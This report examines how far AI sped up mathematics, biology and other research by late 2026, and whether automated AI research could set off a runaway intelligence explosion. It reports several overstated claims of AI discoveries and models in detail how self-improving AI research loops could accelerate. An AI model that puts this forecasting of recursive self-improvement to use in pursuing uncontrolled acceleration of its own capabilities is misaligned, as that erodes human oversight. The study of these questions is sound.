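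Publishing so many results at once also lets errors spread. One manuscript claims to settle whether an algorithm could tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, a famous question related to Hilbert's tenth problem. Its argument depends on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so an error in either could undermine it.

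### When a computer accepts a proof that nobody understands

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written at the top of the file. It can't check whether that statement expresses the problem mathematicians wanted to solve, so a person has to compare them. Confirming that they match still doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

This distinction became important in the autumn of 2026, when AI produced proofs for several of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

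Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team later found that the Lean code did not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen says in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that the code probably does contain a valid solution. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two separate proofs.

On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several proof-checkers. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day.

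The table shows how far the checking of these claims had got by late November.

| Claim | Checks so far | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI, 8 September | Lean accepts the formal proof | The written paper makes a different argument |
| 372 groups of results, OpenAI, 6 October | Lean proofs for 42% of the results | Most of the others have no formal check |
| Yang–Mills theory exists, OpenAI, 26 October | Five physicists approved the formal statement and proof | OpenAI has not released the written proof |
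| Navier–Stokes with no outside force, Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November | Largely formalised in Lean | A numerical certificate is missing, and no outsider has reported checking the statement |
| Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Several proof-checkers accept every step | No outsider has reported checking the statement |

The Riemann proof is probably correct, despite the remaining doubts. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was 98% or 99% certain of it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. However, Alpöge admits he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out. The physicists who approved the Yang–Mills proof admitted something similar about its 1,147-page written version.

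How much progress this represents depends on what mathematics is for. AI has already sped the subject up enormously if the aim is to know which statements are true. But if the aim is to find ideas that people can use elsewhere, much of the benefit will come only after mathematicians have read and understood the proofs. A later model might explain them, but someone would still have to check that the explanation matched the code.

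### How much sooner did the answers arrive?

Mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in the first 26 years. AI-assisted proofs have now been claimed for two more, plus half of the Yang–Mills problem, within eleven weeks. At the old rate, solving two problems would take 52 years. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from a single success and because AI companies chose these problems partly for their fame. But even if it is ten times too high, mathematicians gained about five years of progress on these problems in less than three months.

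For the Riemann Hypothesis, the gain could be much smaller. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, AI may have brought the answer forward by only a few months. On the other hand, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

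People were also close to solving Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and Buckmaster were working on it when OpenAI published its solution, and they accused the company of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the accusation is true, part of the apparent speed-up from AI was human work.

The Yang–Mills case suggests that extra research effort can matter even when the ideas already exist. OpenAI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, says he believes ten researchers like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If so, the problem stayed open for three decades mainly because too few people could or would do the work. AI is well suited to such problems. Witten expects the unsolved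 half, known as the mass gap, to take much longer because there is no comparable earlier work to build on.

Counting results can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's October result on the zeta function was historic, but within seven weeks the Riemann proof had made it a special case of a more general theorem. The earlier proof's methods may still be useful, but counting both theorems would count some of the same progress twice.

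AI companies have also overstated such results. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that took roughly $2,000 of computing in total. These results were real but less original than the company had suggested. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

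### Biology, medicine and materials

Laboratory scientists have nothing like Lean, so to find out whether an AI's suggestion works, they have to grow the cells, make the material or treat the patients. It is therefore much easier to show that AI has sped up their thinking than that it has sped up their field.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. Among the 153 participants, access to AI produced no significant gain on the main measure, though a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and tested only beginners, so we can't infer from it how much current models help trained biologists, who already know how to handle the equipment and may gain more from help with planning.

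A supposed discovery from September 2026 shows how hard it is to assign credit. Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude might still have saved the researchers time, but to know how much, we would need to compare its work with what they had already found and were about to try. We can't tell from this discovery alone how quickly AI working on its own would make progress in biology.

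Human trials often take years, so a drug that AI helped design in 2025 was very unlikely to win approval by the end of 2026. When a company reports finding a promising compound in months instead of years, it is describing the speed of only one step in drug development. If most of these compounds later fail in patients, as candidate drugs usually do, faster design will produce fewer new medicines than readers of such reports might expect.

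The same caution applies to new materials. A program can propose far more compounds than chemists can make, so the number of predictions measures only output. Progress would require someone to make a proposed material, confirm its structure and find that it does something useful better than existing materials. A material made in an automated laboratory might match the prediction and still be too expensive or fragile to use.

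### More papers everywhere

Paper counts seem to offer a way to compare fields, since scientists in every field write papers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Kusumegi and colleagues of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). AI use was associated with a 24% to 89% increase in output, depending on the field and the author's background. The increases were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among authors whose first language is not English.

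This fits the prediction that AI helps most where research needs little laboratory work, but the language gap suggests that much of the increase came from easier writing. A historian with poor English can now publish a finished argument sooner, which is valuable but doesn't speed up the research. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among papers written with AI, complex language had gone from being a sign of a stronger manuscript to a sign of a weaker one.

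Hao and colleagues, also cited by Castellacci and colleagues, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers whose work used AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, although the range of topics narrowed slightly. These figures almost certainly overstate what AI does for a typical scientist, because people who adopt a new method early may already be more productive or better funded. A study of programmers by He and colleagues found that early adopters were far ahead of their colleagues before they used AI.

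Citations are also an imperfect measure. In *Translating AI into scientific impact*, Tan, Chen and Bu (2026) found that papers outside computer science that cited AI research generally received more citations over the following five years, though the size of the advantage varied a lot between fields. They suggest that communities differ in whether they regard AI methods as legitimate, so a field's small citation advantage could reflect distrust of AI rather than AI being useless there. Citations also take time to accumulate, so five-year counts for papers from 2026 won't be available until 2031.

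Castellacci and colleagues conclude that there is good evidence for individual gains but not for a speed-up of science as a whole. They note that measures of novelty and breakthroughs show no gains comparable to the rise in publications. The studies they cite for this show that publishing more papers did not bring more breakthroughs in the past. But these studies date from 2011 to 2023, which limits their value as evidence against a speed-up, because the models of 2026 may have changed this.

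In medicine, more papers may even create new problems. Only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model, so researchers can't reliably separate papers written with AI from the rest. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found one invented reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023. Readers waste time looking for these references, which offsets some of the time that authors save by using AI.

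### Does the pattern match the prediction?

Jones, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, expected AI to help most in fields that need little physical experiment. Mathematics fits this prediction well. The laboratory sciences have had nothing comparable to the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and the difference is too large for hype alone to explain.

Software fits this pattern less well. Programmers need almost no laboratory equipment, yet a large increase in code has produced only a modest increase in finished software. The scarce input is people's time, especially for deciding what to build and reviewing the result. Not needing physical experiments seems to make a large speed-up possible but not certain.

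Easy, reliable checking may explain more. A mathematician can accept a proof from an unreliable model if Lean has verified it and somebody has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Software tests catch many errors, but they can't show that users will want a program. In biology, checking an idea usually means running the experiment. If this explanation is right, laboratory fields could speed up unevenly, with the largest gains where a quick test reliably predicts the final result. The evidence so far can't separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of not needing physical experiments, because mathematics has both advantages and biology usually has neither.

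The comparison also reflects which fields AI companies have focused on. Mathematics offers them long lists of famous open problems and an easy way to demonstrate success. Nobody has given a model 4,000 open problems in biology, along with the laboratories to test its answers. For a fair comparison, specialists in each field would need to choose the problems in advance, as Bloom did for Epoch, and report every failure and its cost. They would also need to estimate how soon people would have solved the same problems without AI.

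Even that comparison would favour fields with quick results. Suppose AI began to make biologists much better at choosing drug candidates in 2026, and the decisive trials take five years. AI would have almost no effect on the number of approved drugs until about 2031.

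## Can research on AI outrun its own diminishing returns?

Once AI can do AI research, a better algorithm increases the number of AI researchers, because it lets the same chips run more copies of the model. Those copies can look for further improvements that would allow still more copies. Plant breeding has no such feedback loop, since a better variety of corn doesn't produce more plant breeders. But as in other fields, each improvement in AI also makes the next one harder to find. So AI research could speed up or slow down, depending on whether the number of researchers or the difficulty of their work grows faster.

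### When progress feeds on itself

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed. Let A be the level of software, measured by how many AI researchers those chips can run. Research effort is then proportional to A, so we can replace S in the idea production function with c · A, where c is a constant:

growth rate of A = α · (c · A)^λ · A^(−β) = constant · A^(λ − β)

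Software's growth rate rises as software improves if λ/β is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays constant if it is exactly 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β − λ). The table compares two loops with λ = 1, each of which takes a year to complete its first doubling.

| Doubling | Months needed, λ/β = 0.7 | Months needed, λ/β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
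| 2nd | 16 | 9.5 |
| 3rd | 22 | 7.6 |
| 4th | 29 | 6.0 |
| 5th | 39 | 4.8 |
| 10th | 174 | 1.5 |
| First ten together | 53 years | 4.4 years |

In the second loop, the doubling times add up to just under five years, even with infinitely many doublings. The equation therefore implies that software becomes infinitely good within five years, though in reality something would stop the process first. Crowding makes both loops change pace more gradually. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio is still 1.5, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, instead of 21%.

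*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, gives human population as a historical example of accelerating growth. The population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people produced more ideas for growing food, and the extra food supported more people. That acceleration has since ended, and Forethought expects any acceleration in AI to end eventually too.

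A feedback loop that slows down can still make AI software much more efficient. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that fully automating AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At a ratio of 0.7, an eightfold speedup would wear off after software efficiency had doubled seven times, a 128-fold gain. If each doubling took a year before automation, those seven would take about two and a half years.

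### Is the ratio above 1?

Answering this requires only the ratio of λ to β, which over a period of steady growth equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For comparison, Bloom and colleagues' figures give a ratio of about 5 for transistor counts, 0.3 for the American economy and 0.14 for corn. Growth in corn yields would slow even if every doubling of yields also doubled the number of breeders.

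The estimates for software are much closer to 1.

| What improved | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | none given |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | none given |
| AI software as a whole | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The chess estimate comes from Erdil and colleagues, and those for vision and language models from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Forethought reports the figures for linear programming and problem solvers. The second-to-last row is from Davidson and Houlden, and the last is from Tadepalli. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 report started much of this debate, found a range of 1 to 4 before allowing for a shortage of computing power for experiments. According to Forethought, they consider 0.5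 to 2 reasonable after allowing for it.

Most of the ranges include 1, so we can't tell from the data whether the loop would speed up. The central estimates also depend heavily on what counts as better software. Tadepalli combines four measures of efficiency growth and divides the result by staff growth at AI companies, which is about 2.3-fold a year. The ratio would have been 1.36 if he had used only the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test, and 0.1 if he had used only improvements that work equally well at any scale.

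That very low figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest depended on using more computing power. If AI companies stopped adding chips, the kind of progress they have made so far might soon stop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large models because chips were becoming more plentiful, and that with a fixed supply they might have found different ones.

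The result also depends on how we measure research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort tripled each year, since both staff and computing power for experiments grew at roughly that rate. If we divide Tadepalli's efficiency growth by this figure instead of his own, the ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.84, so a modest change in the measure turns a loop that speeds up into one that slows down.

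Better software can also make each AI researcher smarter, an effect that estimates based only on efficiency leave out. Davidson and Houlden raise their estimate to account for this and lower it to account for limits on experiments. Both adjustments rely partly on judgement.

### More researchers, or better ones?

Extra copies help little if they can't do the tasks that are holding up the research, as in Benjamin Jones's model. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must become cheaper to run and the share of tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough. Learning new tasks isn't enough if AI doesn't also get cheaper, because a fixed amount of AI labour would have to cover more and more work.

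Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. He combines the growth of this horizon with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. His central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

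This gives a ratio of 3.45 for the second condition, well above the required 1. But both conditions hold in only 49% of his simulations, and he warns against treating that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. His more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Even this result assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. But choosing which experiment to run might take a good researcher ten minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

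### Chips can join the loop

AI could also design better chips or build more of them, which would allow more copies of AI to run. Forethought estimates the chance that each feedback loop would keep accelerating on its own once AI does all the relevant work, assuming nobody deliberately slows it down.

| Loop | How AI adds to research effort | Estimated ratio | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
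| Software | Better algorithms and training data | About 1 | About 50% |
| Chip technology | More computing power per chip | About 4 | About 65% |
| Chip production | More chips, built by robots | Above 1 | About 80% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts with a historical ratio of about 5, then lowers it to 3 because people's thinking is only part of the research effort. It doubles this to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train smarter models, then reduces it to 4 because the easiest improvements will be gone. Acceleration is still uncertain at a ratio of 4, because experts think current chip technology is approaching physical limits, and past growth is weak evidence of what happens there.

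Chip production has the highest probability because it needs few new ideas. If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Any improvement in the robots would then accelerate growth. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, though innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

Forethought adds the ratios together when several loops run at once. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three loops. These percentages are guesses, and the loops could easily fail together. For instance, if extra intelligence helped little with research, all three would be weaker.

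The software loop has the lowest probability but gets the most attention because it could run fastest. A company can install a better algorithm on all its chips without building anything, while a new chip design needs a factory. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that the software loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They hold the number of chips constant, which probably makes these estimates too low. The estimates also depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they put between a million-fold and ten-quadrillion-fold.

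### Who gets the chips for experiments?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't give them more chips. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Suppose thinking and experiments each account for half of research effort. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise total effort by only 41%, and a loop's ratio of 1.5 would fall to 0.75.

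This calculation still assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips, which is false if the bottleneck parameter, θ, is below zero. With equal weights on thinking and experiments, the maximum speed-up is then 2^(−1/θ), which is 32-fold if θ is −0.2, about sixfold if it is −0.4 and twofold if it is −1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power at AI companies. In their main model, the two are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an acceleration. But when they account for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. The result depends on whether progress needs those large experiments, and their data are too limited to establish that.

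Tom Davidson answers the objection in a 2025 essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* His best argument is that researchers need experiments rather than chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of researchers.

A sceptic could reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and better software doesn't allow more of them. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. Yet algorithms kept improving, which is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments. It doesn't show they could keep doing so with a fixed number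 of chips, since even the smaller experiments grew during that decade.

Davidson also doubts that estimates of θ from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Automated researchers might also be smarter than existing researchers, whereas extra factory workers are no smarter than existing workers. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated the effect of making every researcher as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was that AI progress would become six times faster.

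A reader commented under the essay that the formula gives absurd results for other starting points. If an AI industry had today's chips but only one slow researcher, a θ of about −0.4 would imply that billions of superintelligent assistants could make progress only a few times faster than that researcher could alone. The real industry already does far better than that. The ceiling therefore depends on how scarce chips are compared with researchers today, which we can't learn from the formula alone.

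Davidson thinks θ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the shortage of chips makes little difference until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware, at 10–40%. Although he argues against the objection that a shortage of chips would stop the loop, his estimate leaves plenty of room for that to happen.

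### Can a million copies work at once?

If a field can use only so many researchers at once, as Trammell argues, λ/β alone doesn't determine whether an explosion occurs. A ratio below 1 would still rule one out in his model, but a ratio above 1 would no longer guarantee one, because the outcome would also depend on how quickly better tools let more researchers work together.

If those tools improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual prediction holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, growth accelerates less sharply. If they improve only as fast as ordinary growth requires, automation may permanently speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

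More chips can't remove all the waiting, because many steps of a training run have to happen in order. A company also couldn't skip the research by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions.

AI researchers also have some advantages over human teams. They won't leave to found a rival company, and developers could eventually reduce the copies' shared biases by training them to think differently. Trammell expects automation to produce a technological explosion eventually, but he thinks the usual evidence is not enough to estimate when. Nobody has yet measured how quickly coordination tools improve, so his objection mainly adds uncertainty.

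### Growth can be explosive without becoming infinite

The loop with a ratio of 1.5 reaches infinity because, in the equation, every improvement immediately helps produce the next. Real AI companies have to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to complete one loop, and shows that it determines what kind of explosion is possible.

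If every generation of AI takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year. Each produces a finite improvement, so AI can't become infinitely capable by any particular date, however large the improvements are. For that to happen, the generations have to get shorter quickly enough. Infinitely many fit into two years if they take one year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on. But if they take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, the total time grows without limit.

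In the 1.5 loop, doubling times fall to three months at the seventh doubling. If a new generation of models takes longer than that to develop, the equation soon becomes wrong because it includes help from models that don't exist yet. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which companies retrain their models from scratch and use some of the software progress to shorten training. Their broad conclusions stayed the same.

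Ord's argument allows for very fast growth. A system that squared its capability every year would soon outgrow any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite in reality. His argument shows that "faster than exponential" and "infinite by a certain date" are different predictions, although the usual equations make them look the same.

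He also questions whether these models predict an explosion in intelligence. Most of them measure efficiency, so they predict an enormous supply of AI labour instead. That labour might still be poor at work where nobody can easily check the answer. On some measures, even an infinite score would not be very impressive. An AI that never made a mistake on METR's tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still lack creativity or be slow to learn new skills.

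### What happened in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the loop was by September 2026. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so each doubling of effort yielded roughly one doubling of efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to keep accelerating by itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise effort by about 15%.

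One estimate puts the actual figure at 9% or less. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the leading Claude models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point, compounded. This is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because working faster doesn't give staff more chips for experiments.

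But the conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% figure exceeds it. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a note on METR's website, two of them say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

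Anthropic's own figures show AI doing more of the research. The company says that Claude leads about a quarter of this work (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated this figure by dividing its research into 378 kinds of task and weighting them by staff time. The company hasn't published the list or the individual ratings. The share is also a poor guide to the speed of research, since progress may depend on the other three-quarters of the work.

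The best evidence on speed comes from a METR study published on 5 November. The researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that they found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and says that growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

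The study has serious weaknesses. Its index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would have helped other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

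Even a real doubling in speed wouldn't show that λ/β is above 1. A loop with a ratio of 0.7 also speeds up when AI takes over more of the work, and Anthropic's staff and computing power don't stay fixed as the condition requires. METR found that AI was still mainly assisting people rather than making major advances on its own, though there were signs that this could soon change. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. With λ at 0.75, twelve times the effort should make progress about six times as fast. The company's progress was only about twice as fast, so either the employees overestimated their gains or something other than their speed was limiting the research.

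### What other fields would receive

Improvements in AI software could also supply researchers to other fields, such as plant breeding and chemistry. Davidson and Houlden give a speculative example in which the software loop turns 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million more capable ones, with no additional chips. If 1 per cent of them went to a field that already has 10,000 researchers, the original group would add 300, which would hardly be noticeable, while the larger group would add 300,000. If each of those 300,000 did only as much as one human researcher, they would raise the field's effort 31-fold and, with λ at 0.75, initially make progress about 13 times as fast.

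If the loop slows early, the supply of AI researchers will depend much more on how many chips companies can buy. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, so other fields could still get a lot of help, but it would arrive over years rather than months.

A runaway loop might also produce AI researchers that are skilled in only some fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. An AI could become extremely good at making AI more efficient without learning much about breeding corn. Some fields would then gain millions of new researchers, while others would gain very few they could use.

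## How does progress in one field help or limit the others?

A leading field can help the rest by supplying better tools or more researchers, as chip design has done for almost every science. But much of what people want from research, such as a long life or a high standard of living, depends on many fields, so slow fields limit overall progress. Economists call the first effect a spillover and the second complementarity. Growth models published in 2026 include both, yet some forecast explosive growth within years and others only a slow acceleration, largely because they differ in how strong complementarity is.

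### How AI connects research fields

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Much of the connection comes from AI workers, which can work in any sector where AI can do some of the tasks. If AI does 20% of the tasks in plant breeding, a better AI algorithm adds to the research effort there even if breeders don't know about it.

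This creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, described in the previous section, AI workers increase their own number by improving algorithms and chips. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by the same economists, states this condition in terms of money, saying that each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. Checking this condition requires only labour's share of income, how fast returns diminish in the technology sectors, and the automated share of each sector.

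### An example with two fields

Suppose the economy has only two research fields, software and chips, with fixed numbers of human researchers and chips in use. The number of AI workers is then proportional to software efficiency times the power of each chip.

If AI does a share f of the tasks in a field and θ is 0, doubling the number of AI workers multiplies that field's research effort by 2^f. A full doubling of effort lets a field's technology double λ/β times before progress slows to its old rate. One doubling of AI workers therefore leads to this many further doublings:

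loop strength = f(software) × λ/β(software) + f(chips) × λ/β(chips)

The estimates in the previous section put λ/β at roughly 1 for software and 5 for chips. Suppose AI does half of software research and a tenth of chip research. Doubling the number of AI workers raises effort in software 1.41-fold, which yields half a doubling of software efficiency. It raises effort in chips only 1.07-fold, but this also yields half a doubling because chip technology responds more strongly to effort. The two gains together double the number of AI workers again, so the loop strength is 1 and growth continues at a constant rate. With slightly more automation in either field, growth would accelerate.

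Neither field could manage this alone. If only software research used AI, the first doubling of AI workers would lead to half a doubling, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. These gains would add up to one extra doubling, and then progress would stall.

The economic loop adds a third term. Suppose AI also does a tenth of the work of producing goods and services, and the economy spends a fixed share of its output on chips. Once factories and equipment have grown in step, doubling the number of AI workers raises output, and therefore the number of chips, by a tenth of a doubling. This raises the loop strength to 1.1, so growth accelerates.

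If AI does the same share f of the tasks in all three activities, the loop strength is f × (1 + 5 + 1), which reaches 1 when f is about 14%. Davidson and colleagues find a threshold of 13% in their own model. The close match is partly luck, since their model and estimates are more detailed, but the example shows that the threshold can be so low because chip research has responded strongly to effort, so automating even a small share of it strengthens the loop considerably. In their model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

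Growth also rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate of output. The rise is steep because the feedback repeats. With a loop strength of 0.5, one doubling becomes two doublings, and with 0.9 it becomes ten.

### A singularity within six years

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. They describe this as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation.

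In the example above, the same levels of automation give a loop strength of 1 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 1.3. Software contributes 1 of that 1.3, so the outcome depends heavily on whether software research can nearly sustain itself. If λ/β for software were 0.6, which is within the range of published estimates, the loop strength would be 0.9 and there would be no explosion.

The date is even more sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode. In the single-field equation from the previous section, with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, a ratio of 1.3 gives infinite progress after about seven years, while a ratio of 1.03 takes about 50.

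*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines a single-field model in which an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed deployment delay. However short the delay, technology never becomes infinite at a finite date, which formalizes Ord's point about generation times. Growth could still be extremely fast. With a ratio of 1.5 and a three-month delay, technology that had improved 100-fold could improve roughly ten-billion-fold by a year later. The proof doesn't cover models in which some of the feedback is instantaneous.

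### Adding bottlenecks to the network

The more serious weakness is the assumption that θ is 0, which leaves output without a ceiling. Both the 13% threshold and the six-year result depend on this assumption.

If θ is below 0, the loops weaken as AI workers multiply. Suppose θ is −1, AI does half of a field's tasks, and people and AI initially produce equal amounts per task. Doubling AI's output raises the field's research effort by 33%. Once AI produces ten times as much per task as people, another doubling adds less than 5%, and at a hundred times it adds only 0.5%. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks important, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

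The growth rate of technology depends on how quickly AI takes over human research tasks. If AI's work is already practically unlimited and θ is still −1, the 1/K² formula for research bottlenecks implies that research effort quadruples each time AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks. With the economy's β of 3.1 and λ at 1, technology eventually grows by 2.3% a year if the human share of tasks halves every 20 years, and by 56% a year if it halves every year. Growth is steady in both cases, and would keep accelerating only if each halving took less time than the one before.

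Bottlenecks don't rule out an explosion, but they make the pace of automation the most important unknown. Tadepalli's rough estimate covers only AI research, so it is little help in predicting how soon AI could take over the work of a plant breeder or a surgeon.

### Baumol's cost disease

Fast progress in one industry can raise prices in others. A barber takes about as long to cut hair as a barber did a century ago, but earns far more, because barbers would otherwise leave for better-paid jobs in industries where productivity has risen. The price of a haircut therefore rises relative to manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967, and it became known as Baumol's cost disease.

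It also affects growth. Suppose an economy has two sectors that start out the same size, one growing by 1% a year and the other by 10%. People need the products of both, so the economy's output is the harmonic average of the two sectors' outputs (θ = −1).

| Year | Slow sector | Fast sector | Whole economy | Growth over the next year | Fast sector's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3% | 50% |
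| 10 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 25 | 1.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 1.9% | 11% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 117 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 13,781 | 5.4 | 1.0% | 0.02% |

At first, the economy grows at a rate about halfway between those of the two sectors. But the fast sector's products become so cheap that people spend less and less of their income on them, and growth falls towards the slow sector's rate. After a century the economy is 5.4 times as large as at the start. With an ordinary average of the two sectors' outputs, it would be almost 7,000 times as large.

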